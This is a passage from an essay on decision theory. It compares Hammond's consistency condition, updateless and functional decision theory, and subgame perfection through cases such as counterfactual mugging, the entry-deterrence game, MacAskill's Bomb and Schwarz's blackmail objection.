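Someone who follows Hammond's consistency condition ignores whatever chance has already ruled out. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected with the story of a mother who has one treat and two children. In Wakker's (1997) retelling, in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, the mother would be equally happy for Abigail or Benjamin to have the treat, but she thinks tossing a coin is fairer than choosing. She announces that heads means Abigail and tails means Benjamin. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin suggests tossing again.

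If the mother considers only what can still happen, she has the same options as before the first toss. She can give the treat to Abigail, give it to Benjamin or toss a coin. She preferred to toss the coin then, so she should prefer it now, and again after every toss that picks a child. In fact she gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has already had his chance. Her preference for the coin also conflicts with expected utility theory if the only consequences are who gets the treat. She values the treat going to Abigail and the treat going to Benjamin equally, so she should value a coin toss between them the same as either.

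According to Gul and Lantto, in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina objected that Hammond's argument is circular. Hammond assumes separability, which means that what would have happened on tails doesn't affect the value of what happens on heads. People who depart from expected utility reject this assumption from the outset. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends them by arguing that people can choose effective means to their ends without separability.

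Hammond can answer the story by widening what counts as part of a consequence, so that a treat Abigail wins in a fair toss is a different consequence from one her mother simply hands her. Wakker attributes the mother's preference to fairness and to the commitment she made to her children, and doesn't think the story is about risk.

Wakker has an example of his own that involves only money. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability. On heads, a woman chooses between an even chance of $112 or nothing, an even chance of $100 or nothing, and $40 for sure. On tails, she chooses between an even chance of $100 or nothing and $40 for sure. She gives extra weight to certainty, as people often do in experiments. With a formula that psychologists fitted to such choices, her six plans get these ratings before the toss:

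| Choice on heads | Rating if she would gamble on tails | Rating if she would take $40 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $112 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Even chance of $100 | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| $40 for sure | 23.9 | 25.7 |

When the coin lands heads, her ranking of the $100 gamble and the $40 depends on what she would have chosen on tails, a choice she will never make. She prefers the gamble if she would have gambled on tails, but she prefers the $40 if she would have taken the $40 on tails, because the two choices together then guarantee her $40. Her ranking couldn't depend on the tails choice if she maximized expected utility, since the gap between any two rows would then be the same in both columns.

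Most researchers who accepted this dependence held the choice on tails fixed at whatever the best original plan prescribed. The best plan here is to take the $112 gamble on heads and to gamble on tails, so on their approach she should prefer the $100 gamble to the $40. Wakker argues that we should instead ask what she would do if the $112 gamble weren't available. Her best plan would then be to take $40 on both heads and tails, so she prefers the $40. He concedes that some readers will think such reasoning relies on "vacuous promises" about events that they know won't occur. In his view, those readers should give up resolute choice, the policy of picking the best plan in advance and following it whatever happens.

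The $112 gamble also raises the question of how a lost option can affect a choice among the remaining ones. It can affect people who try to minimize regret, because how much they regret an option depends on what they compare it with. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, explain some common patterns of behaviour by supposing that people still compare their options with forgone opportunities.

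Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, show how an investor's preference can depend on what she would have chosen if an election had gone the other way. She will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after the election. She ranks her four possible plans from best to worst as follows: the wind farm whoever wins; the reactor if the Republican wins and the wind farm if the Democrat wins; the reactor whoever wins; and the wind farm if the Republican wins and the reactor if the Democrat wins. After a Republican victory, she therefore prefers the wind farm if she would have built one under the Democrat, and the reactor if she would have built a reactor.

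People who ignore outcomes that can no longer occur need not maximize expected utility. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, consider a firm that starts production, learns whether its unit costs are high or low, and then makes a marketing decision. Consequentialism, as they define it, requires that the decision after high costs not depend on the payoffs that low costs would have brought. They show that a firm can satisfy this requirement and still carry out its original plan if it considers several probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across them. In two other families of models, the firm can do both only if it departs from expected utility in at most one stage.

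Sarin and Wakker can avoid Hammond's conclusion because they impose their conditions only on the tree being considered and let the order of events matter. In a passage quoted in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Hammond insists that the structure of the tree "must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. His result depends on both this stronger demand and ignoring forgone risks.

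### The tie in the side room

The dispute over forgone risks does not affect the tie between taking and leaving in the side room. Benjamin had an even chance of the treat, and the choice on tails in Wakker's example also had a probability of one half, but nobody can reach the side room. A resolute chooser first works out the probability distribution over outcomes that each plan produces. The room adds nothing to any distribution, so taking and leaving both produce $1,000,000 for certain. Neither Machina's mother nor Hammond's expected-utility maximizer would have a reason to prefer one to the other.

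People who count only possible outcomes therefore accept the tie. If the visitor would take the $1,000 under one theory and leave it under another, both choices are permissible in this building. Breaking the tie would require a reason other than payoff.

With a perfect predictor at the entrance, there is no tie. On this view, a CDT agent that changes its instruction when t passes $1,000 is responding to a payoff that should not count.

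The two theories may still differ in other problems. Hammond requires a rule to cover every finite tree, including one that begins with the visitor already in the side room. If t is $1, a visitor who leaves the money there loses $999. Those who call the two theories equally good when the door works can accept that this loss counts, because it can occur in this tree.

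## The view that whole policies should be scored in advance

Once a coin has landed heads, someone who meets Hammond's consistency condition ignores the payoffs that would have followed tails, since they can no longer happen. Defenders of UDT and FDT still count those payoffs because they hold that an agent chooses a policy, and that the policy's score weights each branch by the probability it had before the agent observed anything.

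### Choosing an output for every input

Dai arrived at this view by asking what a computer program decides when it makes a decision. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a program S receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that runs S inside it. If S returns Y on X, every run of S on X returns Y, and so does every run on X of a different program with the same outputs. An accurate prediction of S depends on its output in the same way.

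An agent that follows the usual rules of probability drops the tails worlds when it sees heads and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent keeps a fixed list of worlds with fixed weights and picks the output whose results have the best weighted average across all of them. It can leave a world out of the calculation only if its answer to X makes no difference there.

An agent that scores whole policies in advance can still use what it observes. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score depends on how much probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. If the first ball is red, the agent then says 4/9, which is also the answer it would reach by updating on the draw. Scoring policies in advance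 and updating lead to different choices only if the agent's answer after one observation affects what happens in a world where it observes something else.

Dai's 2009 rule chooses the answer to one input at a time, which can fail when the answers to different inputs have to fit together. Suppose two copies of an agent see the numbers 1 and 2, and each gets $10 if one of them says A and the other says B. A copy that considers only its answer to "1" has no reason to prefer either letter, and the other copy is in the same position, so both may say A. Dai's 2010 post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* removes the fault by having the agent choose all its answers together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as follows:

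EU(f) = sum over all E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, meaning a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to that history if it uses f, and U(E) is the history's value to the agent. The sum is the policy's advance expected payoff. The agent finds the policy with the highest sum before it looks at its input, then returns the output that policy gives for the input.

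In the equations for FDT, an agent chooses single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which it chooses policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. A CDT agent that sees heads calculates with probabilities conditional on heads, whereas an FDT agent in either version uses the probabilities it had before seeing heads and asks what would follow if its decision procedure returned a given act on the input "heads".

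Yudkowsky and Soares use the transparent Newcomb problem to defend this view. CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they could. Binding oneself takes foresight and often money, so it seems better to act that way without being bound. An EDT agent would also pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full, although economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects to lose by learning something. In their view, both points rest on FDT agents ending up with more money. They find it strange that parents could want to keep the correct theory of rationality from a daughter they love. Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce, accept that an agent should bind itself beforehand but act otherwise if it hasn't, and they see no fault in that. The two sides disagree partly about when to measure an agent's payoff.

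### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, five months before Dai's post. In Dai's version, an agent that pays gives Omega $100 on heads and gets $10,000 on tails. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

This advantage is large enough to remain after big changes to the problem. Even if the coin had only a 1% chance of landing tails, paying would still be slightly better when judged in advance. With a fair coin, paying is better as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

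After the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and brings nothing. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov rules out several easy reasons to pay anyway. The agent hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so it couldn't have signed a contract to pay. It will never meet Omega again. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that some physicists believe in, so almost no other version of the agent collects the $10,000.

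One commenter on the post imagines that the coin lands tails and Omega apologises, explaining that it would have handed over $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that the agent would refuse to pay. The agent would then wish it were the sort of agent that pays, and being that sort of agent means paying on heads. Another commenter replies that the toss is over and that paying now can't make the $10,000 any more likely. Both are right, because the first is talking about which policy to have and the second about what paying now achieves. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, people generally agree that an agent should commit itself to paying if it can do so before the toss, but disagree about what it should do if it hasn't.

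### A version where payers gain however the coin lands

Counterfactual mugging is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who cares only about the branch they are in. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it independently devised a variant for such people, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed and asks for $100 in either case. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

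| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging can say that refusing cost them money only in a branch that didn't happen. Here, whichever way the coin lands, someone who refuses on both sides ends up $9,900 worse off in the branch that does happen than someone who pays on both. The comparison therefore doesn't require averaging over the coin's two outcomes.

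In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong replaces the reward with a threat and makes the order of events explicit. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the setup and asks for $1. After the agent answers, Omega opens the envelope and does $1 million of damage if the prediction is a refusal. One commenter refuses to pay because the agent on the other side of the coin doesn't exist, so nothing that agent does can lead to a punishment. Another points out that the envelope does exist. Since the first commenter would refuse on either side, the prediction inside it would be a refusal.

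This shows that an agent that decides each branch separately can do badly in the only branch it cares about, but not that it should care about the other branch. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a dilemma between psychological twins in separate rooms, who get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A twin that defects gains $1,000 whatever the other does, but the two reason alike, so an FDT agent cooperates for its own benefit. An agent in Leong's problem can reason the same way. If it pays on heads, it would almost certainly have paid on tails, so Omega has predicted that and will pay it $10,000 on heads. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, no money on heads depends on a prediction, so an agent can consistently pay in Leong's problem and refuse in Nesov's.

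If the charge were $200 on tails and $100 on heads, an agent might pay one and not the other, so it would have less reason to treat its answer on heads as settling its answer on tails. An agent that pays on both sides would still end up with $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails. But an agent that takes its tails answer as given would again conclude that paying on heads loses $100 and gains nothing.

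A defender of CDT treats the other answer as fixed in the original version too, so refusing on heads saves $100 whatever Omega has predicted about tails. The same argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and someone who accepts being poorer there can accept it here. The threat in the refined version also complicates matters, because some people who would pay to earn a reward refuse to pay under threat, to avoid encouraging threats. Leong answers that they should assume nobody will ever find out and Omega will never repeat the threat.

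Someone persuaded by the dilemma to count the other branch still has to decide how much to count it. Suppose they treat the answers on heads and tails as separate, and value a dollar in the branch that didn't happen at w times a dollar in the branch that did. In both Nesov's problem and Leong's, paying $100 for $10,000 in the other branch is then worthwhile if w is above 0.01. In the refined version, w only has to be above one in a million. UDT values the two sides of a fair coin equally, so its w is 1, but someone with a w of 0.1 would act the same way in all three problems. In a discussion of *$1000 USD Prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, Leong says the dilemma made him more enthusiastic about thinking in terms of policies rather than actions.

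### Whether a function has an output nobody asks for

A policy can be scored in advance only if it specifies something definite for branches the agent never reaches. Nesov defended this idea in an exchange with Said Achmiz, another LessWrong writer. He imagined a procedure f that takes a text describing an observation, always finishes, and returns 0 or 1 depending only on the text. Nobody ever runs f on the text "green sky", but f("green sky") still has a definite value, and if that value is 0, anyone who claims it is 1 is wrong.

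Achmiz replied that a function nobody calls returns nothing, neither 0 nor 1. We can reasonably ask what someone would do if the sky turned green, but any answer has to suppose that it has. Nesov answered that facts about the function f can matter even if nobody runs it on the input "green sky". We might prove, without computing either value, that f("green sky") equals another function's output on "blue sky". Achmiz didn't see how this was relevant.

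Nesov is right about procedures like f. A calculator that nobody asks for 6288 + 1048 would still show 7336 if asked, and an engineer could learn this from the circuit diagram. The predictor at the side room needs only this kind of information to sort her visitors. Achmiz is right that in such a case no output appears, so nobody receives the payoff that would have followed. But Achmiz also allows that we can ask what someone would do if the event occurred, and a policy's instruction for an unreached branch answers that question.

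The example of f doesn't show that such an instruction matters when nobody reads it, or that 0 would be a better output than 1. It also assumes a fully specified procedure, whereas what a person would do on seeing a green sky may depend on details the question leaves out.

### Inputs that nobody could truthfully receive

With a perfect predictor, some situations are contradictory. If the driver in Parfit's story never errs, an agent who wouldn't pay can't arrive in the city. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if we suppose that this agent has arrived, we can prove both that it pays and that it doesn't. This makes it unclear what the driver is predicting.

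We can avoid the contradiction by asking how the agent responds to an input. A program that receives the text "you are in the city" will return something even if the text is false. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging uses this. When the coin lands tails, the function that stands for Omega computes what S would return on the input "heads", which is false in that run. So a UDT policy can include an answer to an input that the agent could never receive truthfully.

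An agent that sees two full boxes can't be certain that it is standing in front of them, because its procedure would go through the same steps if the predictor were working out what it would do. Nesov therefore says that an agent who would take both boxes is in an impossible situation if it sees them full. Achmiz finds this incoherent, since whatever is happening to someone must be possible. The disagreement matters a great deal in Bomb, a case where the best policy in advance tells an agent to take a box that visibly contains a bomb.

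Treating situations as inputs doesn't tell us how to compare the possible outputs. An FDT agent comparing two acts still needs a counterpossible, since it must suppose, for at least one of them, that a mathematical function has a value it doesn't have. Schwarz asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses that act, which involves no contradiction because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They object that the agent would also have to imagine its predictors responding as if its actual function had behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

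*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives an example of how these suppositions can go wrong. Soares and Fallenstein define a version of UDT that looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then the second-best, and so on, and recommends the first action for which it finds a proof. Suppose High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1, and the algorithm advises a program that always chooses Low. The algorithm can prove that the program never chooses Med. A false premise implies anything, so it can prove that if the program chooses Med, the outcome is 3. If it tries Med before High, it recommends Med. The error doesn't arise when the algorithm evaluates its own actions, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to say what would have happened.

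### Where the score is a tie

When the door to the side room always works and there is no predictor, taking and leaving score the same in advance, so UDT doesn't rank one above the other. FDT doesn't either, because changing the procedure's output on an input that nobody supplies or asks about changes nothing else.

The proof-searching algorithm breaks such ties by choosing the action it considers first, since both taking and leaving provably lead to $1,000,000. If the order is alphabetical, "leave" comes before "take", and a visitor who somehow got into the room would leave $1,000 on the table even if t were only $1. Renaming "take" as "grab" would make the algorithm choose taking instead. The algorithm also chooses the first action in alphabetical order if it finds no proof at all. These conventions ensure that the program returns something, but they are no reason to think one policy better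 than the other.

Dai's proposal about which worlds to consider might remove many ties. He suggests that by default an agent should care about every structure that mathematics can describe, since we can't rule out that all of them exist. In some of those structures the door fails. If the agent gives them any weight, and the policies tie everywhere else, taking the $1,000 is better whenever t is below $1,000. The agent's preference would then come from worlds other than the one with the working door.

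### Which prior to score with

An agent that never updates depends heavily on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. In Dai's theory, whoever writes the program also chooses the list of worlds and their weights. Yudkowsky and Soares allow an agent's model of the world to include what it has observed. An FDT agent whose model already included the heads result would keep its $100.

A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's amounts, before the box is opened, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. If p is 50%, an agent that scores its policies before opening the box will refuse Omega even after Omega steps out. An agent that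 scores them after meeting Omega but before the toss will pay. Another commenter asked why anyone should use old probabilities instead of what they now believe. But an agent that uses everything it now believes also knows that it lost the toss, so it refuses. A defender of paying therefore has to justify scoring policies at some point between these two extremes.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto criticizes this view by considering how several agents who follow it would interact. Letting later actions depend on later information helps an agent respond well, but other agents may exploit that dependence. Whether the benefit is worth the risk depends on the agent's prior, and no rule gives the answer for every prior.

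Bargaining over $100 shows the difficulty. Two agents each decide in advance either to insist on $80 whatever they learn or to be flexible. Two flexible agents get $50 each, a flexible agent gets $20 from one that insists, and two that insist get nothing. If q is the probability that the other agent is flexible, insisting is worth 80q and being flexible is worth 20 + 30q, so insisting is better if q is above 0.4. Two agents that each put q at 0.5 will both insist and get nothing, even if each learns that the other is insisting, because the policies they chose ignore this information.

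Yudkowsky replied to Soto that updateless agents do learn, and that they respond to new information in the way their past selves would have wanted. In his view, they therefore never have a reason to stay ignorant unless somebody sets out to punish them for knowing something. Soto agreed and said his argument already assumed this. He also granted that an agent that simply wants the best average by its own prior should be updateless. But he worries that agents with different priors will choose policies that clash, and that in complicated environments they may do worse on average than agents that update. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate, but Soto doubts it because agents that get better at coordinating also get better at tricking one another.

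Another commenter questioned whether refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging shows any inconsistency. What philosophers call a sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them, so it expects to refuse and then follows its plan by refusing. Dai answered that before the toss such an agent would still rewrite itself, if it could, into one that pays. A theory seemed to him to lack something if agents who follow it would choose to abandon it, though another participant asked why that should count against the theory.

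Some people would limit how much an agent commits to in advance. A commenter on Soto's post proposed that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it would still pay when Omega tosses a coin. Soto replied that calculation and observation can't be sharply separated, and that other agents might still gain by committing themselves before they had thought things through. Another drawback is that if Omega used an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit. The commenter accepts this because such cases are probably rare.

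## The view that every choice must be right where it is made

An agent that scores its policies in advance will sometimes knowingly take the worse option, such as handing over $100 after Omega's coin has landed heads. Many game theorists and causal decision theorists think a rational agent wouldn't do this. On their view, a choice is right only if it has the best local expected payoff, which is the expected payoff given that the agent has reached the branch. They apply this standard to every branch, including those that are never reached. A theory can therefore be wrong about a situation even if the error never loses its followers any money.

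### An incumbent that threatens a price war

The economist Reinhard Selten brought this standard into game theory in 1965 with a requirement called subgame perfection. In a game that illustrates it, a rival decides whether to enter a market that one firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the rival enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| What happens | Incumbent gets | Rival gets |
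|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Rival enters, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| Rival enters, incumbent fights | f | −1 |

Suppose f is 0. In one equilibrium, the incumbent plans to fight and the rival stays out. The rival would get −1 instead of 0 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because the rival never enters, so neither would gain by changing its plan alone.

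Selten's requirement, subgame perfection, excludes this equilibrium. A subgame is a part of a game that the players could play on its own, starting from a point where the player to move knows everything that has happened. Subgame perfection requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the strategies never reach. Once the rival has entered, only the incumbent's decision is left. The incumbent accommodates, because accommodating gives it a payoff of 1 and fighting gives 0. The rival foresees this and enters, so the incumbent ends up with 1.

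A locally rational incumbent fights only if f exceeds 1. If f rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the incumbent's payoff rises from 1 to 2, although no price war happens at either value. An incumbent that rivals can recognise as committed to fighting gets 2 for any f.

Now suppose that one rival in 1,000 enters regardless. The committed fighter's average payoff is

0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × f = 1.998 + 0.001f

An incumbent known to accommodate gets 1, because every rival enters. Judged in advance, commitment is therefore better unless f is below −998. If f is between −998 and 1, the incumbent does better on average as a committed fighter, but whenever it has to fight, it would do better to accommodate.

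Selten's requirement is partly a claim about what the rival should expect. A rival who knows the incumbent's payoffs, and knows that nothing binds it, has no reason to believe the threat. Commitment can still be valuable on this view, and the dispute with UDT is about an incumbent that has made no binding commitment. Suppose the incumbent can first sign a public contract to pay 2 if it accommodates a rival. With f at 0, accommodating would then leave it with −1, so it would fight, and the rival would stay out. Under subgame perfection, the incumbent should sign, even though it will never pay the penalty.

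Selten himself doubted that people should always follow such reasoning. In 1978 he described a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of twenty towns, one after another. In the last town the store has no later rival to deter, so it accommodates. A fight in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted the logic, but said that in the store's position he would try to deter the early rivals by fighting.

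### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

Philosophers took up the same problem in the debate over nuclear deterrence. A government might gain nothing by retaliating after a nuclear attack, yet the enemy's expectation that it would retaliate might prevent the attack. Gregory Kavka argued in 1978 that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. David Lewis and Derek Parfit likewise held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that is irrational to act on. In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

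The philosopher William MacAskill defends a similar position in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposes judging acts, characters and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. Defecting may then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be because others respond to one's character. MacAskill sees no contradiction here, since the disposition to cooperate is rational and the act of cooperating isn't. By this reasoning, the incumbent would do well to become a fighter, but would still act irrationally if it ever fought.

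David Gauthier replied that if it is rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out. A government that adopts a policy of retaliation has already taken into account that deterrence may fail. If the policy was best even with that risk, Gauthier argued, then retaliating is rational too. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* counts him as a forerunner of FDT, which it describes informally as the advice to act as you would wish you had committed to act.

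Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle makes it less clear that an agent can adopt such a plan. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The billionaire pays before the afternoon, and you are free to change your mind. Kavka argued that you can't form the intention, because you know that by then you will have no reason to drink. If Gauthier is right, you will have a reason, since the plan of intending to drink and then drinking is better than having no such plan.

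In 1994 Gauthier narrowed his claim, holding that an agent should carry out a plan only if it still expects to do better by carrying it out than it would have done without the plan. The traveller who pays Parfit's driver passes this test, because losing $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. An incumbent with f at 0 fails it once a rival has entered, because it would get 0 by fighting and would have had 1 if it had never planned to fight. Gauthier's later view therefore supports keeping a promise that has worked but not carrying out a threat that has failed, so rivals who know that an incumbent holds this view will enter.

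Some writers blame the local standard for such losses. Greene, in *Rationality and Success*, argues that standard decision theory gives special status to the moment of decision, which makes agents less successful than they could be. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) leaves decision theory unchanged and explains the same recommendations by a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. We could then say that the incumbent has a reason to fight without claiming that fighting gives it the best payoff after entry.

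### A box with a visible bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100. Left is free but contains a live bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor predicted the agent's choice by running a simulation of it. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She is wrong only once in 10²⁴ cases. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to what it does.

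CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because an agent whose decision procedure returns Left almost certainly finds no bomb there and saves $100.

To compare the two policies in advance, let D be the amount of money that is as bad to lose as burning to death.

Average cost of taking Left = D ÷ 10²⁴

Average cost of taking Right = $100

Judged in advance, taking Left is better if D is below 10²⁶ dollars. If D were ten billion dollars, taking Left would cost a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average.

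An agent who would take Right sees the bomb nearly every time. An agent who would take Left sees it extremely rarely, but it can happen, so D still counts in the expected payoff calculated in advance. If the predictor never erred, D would drop out of that calculation, and the policy of taking Left would be better however bad the death was. Someone who judges the choice at the point where the agent makes it compares D with $100 and takes Right, whatever the error rate.

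MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each option will give it should choose the option with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it, since no uncertainty is left for a theory of expected payoff to deal with. Someone might object that nobody should be completely certain about the contents of a box. MacAskill replies that an agent can be certain of whatever is part of its evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve him just as well.

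Several people who commented on his essay reply that Parfit's traveller also has guaranteed payoffs. Once in the city, the traveller loses $1,000 by paying and nothing by refusing. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay has therefore given up the principle. Its defenders can consistently say that the traveller should refuse, or should have found a way to bind itself beforehand. But then the case is no longer an independent reason to accept the principle.

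The researcher Abram Demski, who also commented, compares the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. The loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. MacAskill starts the problem after the agent has seen the bomb, but Demski thinks a decision problem should include some account of how agents get into it. He also thinks we should judge agents by how they do from the start. If we remove the predictor and offer the agent a choice between the bomb and a $100 fee, FDT also recommends paying.

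The comparison with a lost bet supports having the policy, but it doesn't settle whether to follow it after seeing the bomb. A gambler who has lost usually can't take the bet back, whereas the agent can still pay $100 to avoid the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares, as MacAskill quotes them, accept that an FDT agent takes the act with the best result across its hypothetical worlds, even if it does badly in the world it observes.

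Demski describes the dispute in terms of game theory. If we treat a decision problem as a single-player game, UDT selects the best strategy for the whole game, while CDT adds Selten's requirement that the strategy also be best in every subgame.

### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the agent in the predictor's simulation sees a bomb, and one commenter points out that FDT's advice depends on this. A policy can include one instruction for when the Left box contains a bomb and another for when it is empty, and the predictor learns only the instruction that her simulation tests.

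| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | D ÷ 10²⁴ | D ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Take Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left | About $100 | $100 ÷ 10²⁴ |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the policy in the middle row is best. Its followers nearly always find an empty Left box and take it, and in the rare case of an error they pay $100 to avoid the bomb. UDT and CDT then recommend the same choice to an agent who sees a bomb, so the objection works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

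In that case, an agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether it is real or simulated. The same commenter imagined a selfish agent arguing for taking Right. If it is simulated, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, so the choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking Left will kill it. UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without considering which person in a history is the agent. Another participant replied that a selfish agent would still want to commit to Left before opening its eyes. The first commenter agreed but saw no answer to an agent who says that it made no such commitment and is now looking at a bomb.

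Another commenter thinks the tiny probability and the horrible death mislead our intuitions. The commenter supposes that most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 but had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, although people routinely accept much larger risks for less. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $100. FDT still tells an agent that sees the fine waiting in Left to pay $1,000 instead of $100. This is easier to accept than burning to death, but it still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

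### Schwarz on being blackmailed for a dollar

Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer will reveal something you have done, which would ruin you, unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in this situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you choose now can change that.

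One commenter objected that FDT does recommend paying if the blackmailer is fallible enough. Suppose she demands $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and she approaches everyone who would pay. Judged in advance, refusing is then better only if she approaches fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. Schwarz accepted that FDT's advice depends on her error rate, but his objection needs only one case in which she is reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, because someone who follows that advice after being approached by mistake accepts ruin to save $1.

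Schwarz also objects that FDT favours refusing because of what happens in worlds where nobody blackmails the agent and there is nothing to refuse. He thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. He would compare theories by how their followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, and he expects selfish CDT agents to do better by that measure. He concedes that he can't prove his judgement about blackmail from premises both sides accept, and neither can Yudkowsky and Soares.

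In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. So, according to Schwarz, FDT tells him to have children and be miserable. He would be accepting a worse life because of a branch in which he was never born, even though he knows that he exists.

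Some readers replied that the case is unfair or contradictory. One argued that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence also depended on it, which leads to an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that the man only needs some reason to believe that his father's choice was the same. Another reader said that the case gives CDT and FDT agents different options, because a CDT agent can have a good life without children, whereas an FDT agent who chose not to have them would probably not exist.

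A commenter called D suggested a more ordinary case, which Schwarz then spelled out. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back but cannot make him pay. She convinces him that she had worked out on Monday that FDT would recommend returning the money, and that she paid him $20 instead of $10 because this amused her so much. If Fred follows FDT, he compares the $11 he keeps by returning the money with the $10 he would have received if FDT had recommended against it, so he hands over the $9. A CDT agent would keep the $9 because the $20 is already in his wallet.

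Schwarz agrees that agents who refuse blackmail have an advantage, but he would get it by changing what the agent wants. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in can refuse blackmail while following CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. In the entry game, an incumbent that enjoyed price wars enough to raise f above 1 would keep rivals out and meet Selten's requirement. It would gain from a different payoff in a branch it never reaches. One commenter objects that Schwarz's approach blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategies, and so removes the standard for judging a decision theory.

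### How much the agent must know about the predictor

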